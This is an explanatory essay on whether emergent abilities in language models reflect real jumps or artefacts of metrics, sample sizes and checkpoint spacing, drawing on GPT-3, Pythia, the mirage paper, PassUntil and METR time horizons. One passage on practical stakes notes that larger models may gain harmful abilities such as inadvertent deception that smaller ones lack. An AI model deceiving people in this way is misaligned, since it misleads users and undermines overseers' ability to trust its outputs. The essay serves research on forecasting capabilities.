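# Is emergence with scale a measurement artefact? Scores, measurement windows and each training run's own clock

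## What is measured when an ability is said to emerge

An ability is said to emerge with scale when smaller neural networks lack it, or do no better than guessing, and larger ones clearly have it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of examples from language models, which are networks that continue a text by predicting what comes next. One is arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested each of the model's eight sizes on 2,000 three-digit additions, such as 556 plus 497, with fifty worked examples before each question. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

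| Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 6.41 × 10²⁰ | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.37 × 10²¹ | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.77 × 10²¹ | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.20 × 10²² | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 80.4% |

On a graph, this is a flat line along the bottom followed by a steep climb. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compared the shape to a hockey stick.

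A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. During training, the model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Each such adjustment is a step and uses a large batch of text. The loss is the average of −log p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On text like the training text, this is called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly six per parameter per token. Each of the eight GPT-3 models was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the largest, with 175 billion parameters, took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ operations,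 close to the figure in the table's last row.

"Scale" can therefore mean parameters, tokens or compute, and these don't have to grow together. In the table, the number of tokens stays constant while parameters and compute increase.

A run is one training of one model, from its random starting weights to its last step, and the run length is its total number of steps or tokens. The seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in the run.

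### Three claims in one definition

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They say nobody could therefore have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The definition rests on the idea that enough quantitative change in a system produces a qualitative change in its behaviour, which goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. The definition makes three claims, which later papers challenge separately.

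One claim is that performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then rises sharply to well above random. The definition doesn't specify how near or how sharply. To find out how common the pattern is, two of its authors manually checked 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests for language models, and labelled as emergent those on which they confidently agreed. They admitted that "near-random" is a matter of judgement. They classified simple arithmetic as smoothly improving and modified arithmetic as emergent. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that BIG-Bench's creators had already tried to quantify the shape of such curves with two indicators, which they named linearity and breakthroughness.

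The definition also claims that the rise was unpredictable, but zero scores in small models don't establish that, because those models may still show signs of the coming improvement. Two years before Wei and colleagues wrote, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had reported that arithmetic in GPT-3-family models improves smoothly with size when measured by the loss on the correct answer. Wei and colleagues likewise found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss was already improving at sizes where the scores were at chance. They replied that this still did not let them predict the scale at which scores would rise. That is a fair reply, but it narrows the claim to one about a particular way of forecasting. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a critique from the study of complex systems, questions the meaning of "cannot be predicted". If it means "not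 by the methods we have", an ability could stop being emergent once somebody found a better predictor, even if no model had changed.

The remaining claim is that something inside the model changed. Wei and colleagues borrow the term "phase transition" from physics, but their evidence consists of test results, which describe only the model's outputs. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, defends the inner change on philosophical grounds. He argues that abilities arise from the cooperation of many simple nonlinear units, as in other complex systems, and that the debate over metrics misses this. He may be right, but a network that fails at addition is also made of cooperating nonlinear units, so we can't use his argument to identify which jumps in scores reflect a reorganisation. That requires examining the model's internals. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning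 Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) does this for models of up to 410 million parameters, and ties sudden gains during training to the moment when the model learns attention patterns (which earlier tokens to draw on) that the task requires.

Any combination of these claims can be true. Water freezes abruptly at a known temperature, so a change can be sudden and still predictable. A model could also reorganise its internals thoroughly while its test scores rose gradually.

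Whether a jump in ability comes from the scoring matters in practice for harmful capabilities, because developers would like to test small, cheap models to learn what a large one will do. Ganguli and colleagues warned that larger models may have harmful abilities that smaller ones lack, and Wei and colleagues mentioned inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content as possible cases. If the scoring causes such a jump, a better metric would have let developers anticipate it, but if not, finding no harmful ability in small models does not show that the large one will lack it.

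### Two curves that look alike

Each point in Wei and colleagues' graphs is a separate model. One can also test successive checkpoints from a single training run and plot their scores against training steps. The scores may stay low and then climb in the same way, but this graph shows when a model of fixed size acquired the ability, rather than how large a finished model had to be before it had the ability. Ganguli and colleagues distinguished the two in a footnote, noting that single models learning small algorithmic tasks can make similar leaps during training, which researchers call "grokking".

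The two curves are easy to confuse. Training compute grows with model size and with every step of a run, so both curves can have compute on the horizontal axis. Pretraining loss falls along both, and people say "emerges" when describing either one.

Yet neither curve determines the other. Suppose an ability arrives suddenly in every run, but later in small models than in large ones. A graph of the finished models will then show a jump between the sizes whose training ended before the ability arrived and the larger sizes whose training continued past that point. The position of the jump depends on when the developer stopped training. If the ability instead arrives at the same step in all sizes, well before training ends, the graph of finished models will be flat even though every run contains a jump.

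### From an answer to a curve

Researchers turn a model's answers into a published graph of either kind through four operations. They score the outputs, average the scores over questions and sometimes over runs, plot the average against some axis, and limit the measurements to a range of model sizes or training steps. Each operation can create or remove a jump.

The GPT-3 addition test uses a threshold score, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer, so a model that gets two digits of three right scores the same as one that produces nonsense. A continuous score, such as the log-probability of the right answer, changes gradually with the model's output probabilities and would register the difference. Wei and colleagues conceded that exact matching may make steady small gains look like emergence, and the argument that emergence is a mirage starts from this point. But they also had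 evidence of the jump under partial-credit scores, on three BIG-Bench tasks in which the model writes out its answer. Several of their other examples are classification tasks, which have no partly correct answers.

A score can also hide a jump in ability. Any one task is a small part of everything a language model predicts, so a model may go from failing at addition to mastering it with almost no change in its pretraining loss. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where single days vary far more than seasonal averages.

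A score is an average over questions, and with too few questions it can hide small gains. On a test of 2,000 questions, the six smallest GPT-3 models answered 3, 9, 6, 11, 15 and 18 correctly. These counts are tiny but rise overall, whereas a test of 100 questions would have shown only zeros and ones. One of the six BIG-Bench tasks for which Wei and colleagues examined the loss has only 32 questions, so a single lucky answer moves the score by three percentage points. Averaging over topics can also hide differences between them. The exam-style benchmark MMLU pools 57 subjects, and when Wei and colleagues separated them by field, the humanities and social sciences had jumped most between the second-largest and the largest models, and science and mathematics least. Training runs with different seeds can differ too, and a graph with one model per point cannot show by how much.

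The point at which a score jumps can depend on whether it is plotted against training compute or parameter count. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its successor Chinchilla has 70 billion, but Chinchilla was trained on about four times as many tokens, so the two used nearly the same compute (5.5 and 5.6 × 10²³ operations). Both do well on MMLU, while the 7-billion-parameter models in both families score at about chance. The two families' scores therefore rise at the same point when plotted against compute, but Chinchilla's rise at a quarter of the size when plotted against parameters. Compute doesn't fully determine when an ability emerges either. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the largest GPT-3 and Google LaMDA models did not, although both were bigger and had used more compute. Wei and colleagues suggested better training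 data as one possible reason, and concluded that emergence probably depends on many correlated variables.

Whether an ability seems to emerge depends partly on the largest model tested and on the gaps between model sizes. With a single example in the prompt, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame. PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters with much the same design, so the earlier graphs had stopped too soon. Gaps matter because a graph doesn't show what happens between the sizes tested. Neighbouring GPT-3 models differ in size by a factor of two or three, except for the last pair, at 13 and 175 billion parameters, where the factor is more than thirteen. Most of the well-known rise in addition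 accuracy falls in that interval, where the graph is just a straight line between two points. Accuracy may have risen gradually across the interval or jumped at 100 billion parameters, and we can't tell which from the eight models tested.

### The Pythia models

Comparing a curve across sizes with a curve along a training run requires both from the same models, and companies seldom publish their checkpoints. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a suite of models for this purpose, which many later studies of emergence use. The team trained each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version without near-duplicates. Within each version, all sizes trained on the same data in the same order, for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens in all. Each model has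 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps.

At any given step, a small and a large Pythia model have been trained on exactly the same text, so the data cannot explain a difference between them. Besides size, however, the models differ in learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters and is about eight times higher in the smallest model than in the largest. The suite also has flaws. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints may not match the data order, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) mentions a known problem with the numerical precision used in training.

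Both imagined cases above have rough counterparts in Pythia. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that, on a handful of simple tasks, models of different sizes tend to develop abilities after the same number of tokens. Biderman and colleagues found a change that did depend on size. After 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions whose terms were frequent in the training data. Smaller models largely lacked this link through the end of their runs. The suite cannot show whether they would have developed it in longer runs.

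How precisely such a change can be dated depends on the measurement window, meaning the part of training that the checkpoints cover and the spacing between them. Few studies use all 154 checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) tests 27, spaced 10,000 steps apart from step 3,000 onward. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples several model families, including Pythia, about once every 20 billion tokens, or roughly 9,500 Pythia steps. The study of behavioural phases doubles the interval each time, so its checkpoint at step 64,000 is followed by one at 128,000. Those checkpoints could date the change that Biderman and colleagues saw after step 65,000 only to within that 64,000-step interval, which is almost half the run.

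## How the scoring rule can create a jump

A model can get better at every token of an answer and still score zero on an exact-match test. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) presents a small mathematical model of this effect and argues that the effect could account for the emergent abilities reported in the literature. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and much of the later debate responds to it.

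### Why gradual gains can look sudden

The derivation starts from scaling laws, the repeated finding that a network's loss on new text falls as a power law in its size. Under a power law, multiplying the number of parameters N by some factor always divides the loss by a fixed factor:

loss per token = (c/N)^a

Here c and a are positive constants. Schaeffer and colleagues use this form only for illustration, and any smooth decline would serve.

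Since the loss on a single token is −log p, the probability of the correct token is

p = exp(−loss)

and climbs gradually towards 1 as the model grows.

Now suppose the correct answer has L tokens and the score gives credit only if all of them are right. If the model has the same chance p at every token, and errors at different tokens are independent, then

exact match ≈ p^L

The alternative is to count mistakes. Token edit distance is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving insertions and deletions aside, its expected value is

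expected errors ≈ L(1 − p)

The table shows this calculation for answers of 10 and 50 tokens. It uses an invented exponent, a = 0.5, so quadrupling the model's size halves the loss.

| Size (smallest model = 1) | Loss per token | p | Exact match, L = 10 | Errors, L = 10 | Exact match, L = 50 | Errors, L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.223 | 0.80 | 11% | 2 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 4.5 | 0.105 | 0.90 | 35% | 1 | 0.5% | 5 |
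| 19 | 0.051 | 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 | 8% | 2.5 |
| 490 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 | 61% | 0.5 |

On the 50-token answers, the second model makes half as many errors as the first, but both would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions. A graph of exact match would show two models at the bottom, one slightly higher and one much higher, even though the error counts fall steadily across the four models.

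Longer answers shift the exact-match curve towards larger models, but they don't make it steeper on a logarithmic size axis. Combining the formulas gives exact match = exp(−L(c/N)^a), where increasing L has the same effect as increasing c. With a = 0.5, going from 10 to 50 tokens moves the whole curve to sizes 25 times larger without changing its shape. The steepness depends only on a, the rate at which the loss on the task falls with size. The shift does change which part of the curve the tested models fall on. With short answers, even the smallest model is some way up the curve, while with long answers several models are still on the flat part at the start.

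### Rescored arithmetic, a survey and jumps made to order

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on arithmetic. They used the four GPT-3 family models available through OpenAI's public interface in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. The researchers scored the same outputs in two ways. Under exact match, performance showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. Under token edit distance, it improved gradually with model size. Because the outputs were identical, only the scoring can explain the difference.

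They also generated more test questions. With these, every model scored above chance even under exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. The arithmetic test supports the derivation well, but four model sizes are limited evidence that performance improves smoothly with scale, and the two largest differ in size by a factor of 26, an even wider gap than in the original GPT-3 results.

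The second test was a survey of published BIG-Bench results, since most of the other model families were not open to outside testing. BIG-Bench's creators had defined an emergence score, which divides the gap between a family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. One large step among many small ones therefore gives a high score. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five ever produced a high score. Schaeffer and colleagues also checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper on emergence, had labelled by hand. More than 92% of the BIG-Bench cases on it appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple choice grade. Multiple choice grade gives 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise.

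Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if a model family acquired an ability suddenly, the change should appear under every reasonable metric. But interpreting the 92% figure requires knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores a task with several metrics. They also note that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, some combinations will show a jump by chance.

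Google's LaMDA family allowed a more direct check, because its outputs were available through BIG-Bench. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored the tasks on which LaMDA's multiple choice grade jumped, using the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two possible outcomes, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability the model gave and the actual outcome (1 or 0), so it changes gradually as the model becomes more confident.

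For the last test, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt gains. They trained small autoencoders on the CIFAR100 photographs. These networks compress an image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then scored the networks by the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs this share stayed near zero and then rose sharply. They also tested transformers (the architecture behind language models) that classify handwritten characters, and an older type of network that recognizes digits. Accuracy on single images rose without a jump, but a jump appeared when the score required every image in a set to be right.

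The image experiments show that a scoring rule alone can produce a jump, but we can't use them to identify which jumps in language models arose that way.

### Does the smooth score measure the ability?

In his blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric but denies that this makes emergence unimportant. Someone who asks what 15 + 23 is wants 38. Wei writes that 37 is perhaps closer than −2.591, but that partial credit for it would be arbitrary and wouldn't help to test whether the model can add. Under edit distance, 39 and 98 are equally close to 38, because each differs from it by one digit.

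Wei grants that a smooth score would matter a great deal if researchers could use it to predict the hard one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Later work provides some. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) relates the rate at which models solve mathematics problems to the probability they give to a reference solution, and checks the relation on the model trained with the most compute. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models varying amounts of help, which yields usable forecasts of accuracy even where small models score near zero without help. Wei's doubt was fair in 2023, but researchers now seem able to make such predictions for some benchmarks.

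Log-probability is a better stand-in on some tasks than on others. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compares the log-probability of models' own answers with whether those answers are correct. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the two correlated almost perfectly for one 8-billion-parameter model, but on other datasets the correlation varied in strength and even in direction. It also tended to be stronger where accuracy was higher, so log-probability may be less reliable for models that still fail a task. However, the probability of a model's own answer is different from the probability it gives to the right one.

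Wei's other objection is that changing the metric doesn't always remove the jump. In one BIG-Bench task, models transliterate text into or out of the International Phonetic Alphabet, and the loss itself has a large kink. He also points to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. The derivation can't produce that shape, because p^L always rises when p does. Either the loss on the correct answer got worse for a while, or the score depended on something other than p^L.

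The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in his blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) that the mirage argument is correct for many curves but that not all emergence is a mirage. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost nothing to almost certain within a short stretch. Many real tasks have a similar threshold. A long chain of reasoning works only if every step works, so its chance of success again follows the formula p^L. Here the all-or-nothing condition is part of the task itself, so changing the metric will not remove it.

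Barak's more serious point is that using the formula for prediction requires knowing the steps, and for many tasks nobody can identify simpler, predictable parts until some model has solved them. A developer may therefore forecast a future model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will solve, even if it uses only ten times the compute of existing models. Slides from a Stanford reading group (2026) raise the related possibility that many of the abilities people care about are not smooth functions of per-token probabilities.

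The loss can also jump, even though it is a continuous score. Barak recalls experiments in which he and colleagues trained networks to compute parity, which is whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. Both the error rate and the loss dropped abruptly, and only the weights on the relevant bits showed gradual progress. These curves show changes during training, however, rather than across model sizes.

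### Errors that come together

The step from p to p^L assumes that errors at different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that this isn't true, but defend the assumption as an approximation that reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

If the model samples each token from its own probabilities, its chance of producing the whole correct answer to a single question is the product of the chances of each correct token, given the correct tokens before it. This follows from the rules of probability and doesn't require the tokens to be independent. The expected exact-match score on that question is therefore exp(−total loss on the answer).

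Applying the formula to the average p can give the wrong score when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, with p = 1, and half are hard, with p = 0.8. The average p is 0.9, so the formula predicts a score of 35% on ten-token answers. The actual score is about 55%, because the model gets every easy question right and 11% of the hard ones. A test that mixes easy and hard questions will tend to show a more gradual rise than the formula predicts.

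If we assume nothing about how errors cluster, the exact-match rate for answers of L tokens with token accuracy p can lie anywhere from 1 − L(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, to p. For ten-token answers, the range is 90% to 99% when p = 0.99, but 0% to 90% when p = 0.90. Token accuracy therefore gives a close estimate of exact match only when a model is nearly perfect.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) studied how models fail as tasks get longer. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and DeepSeek's R1 about 200,000 prompts from eight tasks with a single correct output, such as reversing a list or repeatedly applying a simple formula. They report that assuming independent errors doesn't fit the data well. In their alternative, small errors in the attention mechanism, which sets how much each earlier token counts, add up over the task, and the model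 gives a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold.

Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where c is now the length of the task. Suppose a model gets 90% at length 10. At length 50 this formula gives about 9%, whereas independent errors would give 59%. Accuracy can therefore collapse faster than p^L allows, at least at first (for very long tasks the order reverses). The fit was close for most tasks and failed completely on one.

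Raju and Netrapalli varied task length, not model size, so they did not test emergence with scale. Their account would still allow a new form of the mirage argument. If the noise rate fell smoothly as models grew, accuracy on a long task would stay near zero and then climb.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) estimate from other groups' measurements that only 5 to 10% of the tokens in a text depend on distant context. Most of the risk of error lies in these tokens, because grammar and the surrounding words nearly determine the rest. If a 50-token answer has five such tokens, each with a 5% chance of error, and the other 45 are safe, the model gets it right 77% of the time. A 5% chance of error at all 50 tokens would reduce that to 8%. The paper combines earlier findings, and nobody has yet measured all the quantities together on one benchmark. If its argument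 holds, p^L exaggerates the jump that exact match can create in long prose answers. The argument applies less to sums, where grammar doesn't help with the next digit.

### Wrong options in multiple-choice tests

In a multiple-choice test the model picks a single option, so L is 1 and the formula p^L can't produce a jump. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues found emergence most often under this kind of score. They attribute it to the scoring rule, which gives a question 0 until the correct option overtakes the strongest wrong one, and 1 from then on. But the average score jumps only if many questions switch from 0 to 1 at about the same model size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

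In a follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a partly overlapping team (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied the steps between the loss and the final score. They computed the score in stages for five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. At each stage, they measured how closely the result for each question followed training compute across the models in a family.

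The first stage is the log-probability of the correct option among everything the model could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next stage divides the probability of the correct option by the total probability of the options on offer, which reduced the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to about 40%. Converting the result into right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

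The wrong options cause the loss of correlation. Suppose a model gives the correct option of four a probability of 0.4. If the other three share the remaining 0.6 equally, the model answers correctly, but if one of them has all of it, the model answers wrongly. Correct and wrong options both tend to gain probability as compute grows, but for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude. Averaging over questions doesn't cancel out these fluctuations. A shift of probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is probable enough to compete with the correct option.

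This complicates the LaMDA result. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that it did not restore the lost correlation. Changing the metric can therefore make a curve look gradual without making it predictable. The original claim was that emergence is both sharp and unpredictable, and in multiple-choice tests the Brier score addresses the sharpness much better than the unpredictability.

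### Always picking the likeliest token

The formula p = exp(−loss) gives the chance of a correct token if the model samples at random from its own probabilities. Many tests instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token, so the output is correct only if the correct token ranks first. A correct token with a probability of 0.28 may rank first or third, and the loss is the same in both cases.

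In *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the correct token's rank directly. Their score, RBP_k, is the share of positions in a text at which the correct token is among the model's k most probable tokens, so RBP_1 is the accuracy of greedy decoding one token at a time. They tested 24 models from four families, including Pythia, on encyclopedia articles, program code, legal documents and questions that require several facts. When k was much smaller than the vocabulary, −log RBP_k fell as a power law in model size, with fits about as close as those for the loss.

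For k = 1, even the exponents were similar. On Wikipedia text, the Pythia models' exponents were 0.079 for rank and 0.087 for loss. Rank and loss measure different things, and Yue and colleagues can't fully explain the similarity. The result links this scaling to emergence because the chance that greedy decoding gets n tokens in a row right is about RBP_1 to the power n, which has the same flat start and later climb as before. This estimate still assumes that errors are independent, although Yue and colleagues report that measured success on such sequences follows the predicted curves closely.

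The small exponents point to a limit of this argument, however. Under exact match = exp(−L(c/N)^a), accuracy rises from 10% to 90% when the loss falls by a factor of about 22. With an exponent of 0.1, this would take a model more than 10¹³ times as large. Published jumps occur over much smaller increases in size. In the GPT-3 test of three-digit addition, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 80.4% between 13 and 175 billion parameters, which requires an exponent of about 0.93 under the formula. Exact match can turn a smooth decline in loss into such a jump only if loss on the task falls far faster with model size than loss on ordinary text.

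The smaller GPT-3 models don't lie on the same power law. Working backwards from their scores in the same way gives an exponent of only about 0.08 between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters. At face value, the loss on addition barely changed until 6.7 billion parameters and then fell sharply, which would be a change in the models. Caballero and colleagues (2022) favour this kind of explanation for emergence in general, a real switch from one power law to another. Schaeffer and colleagues contrast it with their own explanation, in which a single power law is enough.

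But very low scores are a poor guide to the loss. A model that only guesses a number within 100 of the right sum will be correct about once in 200 tries, which is close to what the small models achieved. These guesses can make the loss computed from the scores look flat while the actual loss is falling. An earlier finding supports this reading: in GPT-3-family models, the loss on arithmetic improves smoothly. Settling the question would require each model's loss on these particular additions.

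### The strong claim and the weak one

The paper that Schaeffer and colleagues published at NeurIPS contains both a stronger and a weaker form of the mirage claim. One caption opens with the stronger form, that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's chosen metrics" and not by unpredictable changes in the models. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, much the same thing, that the mirage exists only because of the programmers' choice of metric. In the preprint, the caption opens the same way and also ends with the stronger claim. The NeurIPS caption ends with the weaker one, that the choice of metric can explain the observation, which "does not require fundamental changes" in the models.

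The evidence supports the weaker claim that a jump in a threshold score is not by itself evidence of a jump in the model, because smooth improvement can produce the same graph. Anyone who claims that the model itself jumped should also report a continuous score on the same outputs. Some jumps may still be real. The preprint warns readers against concluding that large language models cannot have emergent abilities, but the word "mirage" in its title has tended to distract from that warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases. In others, researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the losses on single examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run.

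## Too few test questions and too few training runs

A model that can solve one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. If its chance of a correct answer is q on every question, the chance that it gets none of n questions right is

(1 − q)^n

A model with a true success rate of q = 0.1% has a 90% chance of scoring zero on n = 100 questions. With n = 10,000, that chance falls to about 0.005%, and the expected number of correct answers is ten. At the usual 95% confidence level, a score of zero on n questions rules out only success rates above roughly 3/n, so a zero on 100 questions is compatible with a true success rate of almost 3%.

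Suppose five models of increasing size have success rates of 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. On a test of 100 questions, the three smallest will most likely score zero, the fourth will get about one answer right and the fifth about ten. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the success rate grew tenfold at every step. A long enough test would show that the small models sometimes succeed, and would provide enough data to fit a trend. The curve would still bend sharply on a linear axis, where 0.001% and 0.1% both look like zero.

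### Sampling until the model succeeds

A computer can generate thousands of new sums, but for most tasks new questions take a lot of work to write. The alternative is to have the model answer the same questions many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this with a method called PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. For each question, they sampled and checked answers until r had passed. If this took K attempts, the estimated success rate was r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and, on most tasks, gave up after 100,000 attempts.

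The method still counts only fully correct answers, so it avoids Wei's objection to partial credit. It also works where the probability of a reference answer would be misleading, such as on coding problems that many different programs can solve.

The estimate for a single question is rough, however. If the true success rate is 0.1% and sampling stops at the first success (r = 1), there is a 10% chance that the success comes within 105 attempts and a 10% chance that it takes more than 2,300. The estimates are also too high on average, by a factor of about seven in this example and about two if sampling stops at the second success (r = 2). Averaging over questions reduces the noise but not this bias.

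Hu and colleagues trained two series of language models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on program code and one on a mixture of code and other text. In both series, the success rates of small models were tiny but rose steadily with size. On three tasks, the success rates closely followed the mirage argument's formula, in which −log(success rate) falls as a power law in the number of parameters. Hu and colleagues then fitted the formula to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of the largest model. They fitted each question separately, and for questions that the small models almost never solved, they also used the loss on the reference answer.

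| Task | Training text | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval | Code and other text | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding (working out dates) | Code and other text | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | Code and other text | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first row, where the prediction is off by only 0.05%, but the last prediction is 19% too high. All four extrapolate only a short way, since the largest model has 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. Still, Emoji Movie is a standard example of an emergent ability, and the method measured progress on it that an ordinary test would have missed. Even the largest model would have had a 90% chance of scoring zero if it had answered each of the 41 questions once.

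At such low rates, lucky guesses matter. Hu and colleagues counted an Emoji Movie answer as correct if it contained the film's title, so a film called "It" was easy to get right by accident. Success on such questions barely depended on model size, so they removed nine of the original 50. They also don't apply PassUntil to multiple-choice tests, because guessing among four options already gives 25% and would hide small improvements.

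### Improvement that speeds up

Some tasks departed from the formula even with finer measurement. Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, −log(success rate) fell faster and faster as models grew, rather than following a power law with a constant exponent. The researchers call this accelerated emergence. On the other three tasks, one or both of the smallest models failed in all 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

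A chain of reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration. If the loss on each step follows its own power law, progress slows as models grow, because the easy steps improve quickly at first and the slowest step then limits the whole chain. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain two circuits, or groups of components, that can each solve the task, and that the better one determines the result.

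Suppose −log(success rate) is 8/N^0.1 for one circuit and 30/N^0.5 for the other, where N is the model's size relative to the smallest. The first circuit is better up to N = 27, where it succeeds 0.3% of the time. Someone extrapolating from models up to that size would predict a success rate of 1.8% at N = 1,000. But the second circuit is better by then, and the actual rate is 39%. Even extremely precise measurements of the small models would not have revealed this.

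The evidence for two circuits is weak. A curve built from two power laws fits the data better than one, but it has twice as many adjustable numbers and is fitted to at most seven model sizes. Each task has only 20 questions, and sampling them 100,000 times doesn't show how the model would do on other questions. Hu and colleagues did not look for the circuits inside the models, and they describe their validation as superficial.

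### When the tasks are too easy

A test with too few difficult tasks can also fail to distinguish between the strongest models. A model that fails 5% of difficult tasks has a 20% chance of passing 31 out of 31, which would give it the same score as a model that never fails. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, ran into this problem with its time-horizon measurements in 2026.

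METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an occasionally updated web page, explains the 50% time horizon. METR estimates how long each task in its suite takes a human expert, runs an AI system on it six times, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. If the system passes most of the longest tasks, there is little data near the crossing point, so its position depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

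In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, at 5.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 12 hours. The revision raised its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new set of tasks and to random noise. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to the curve fitting that reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Since May, the web page has carried a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

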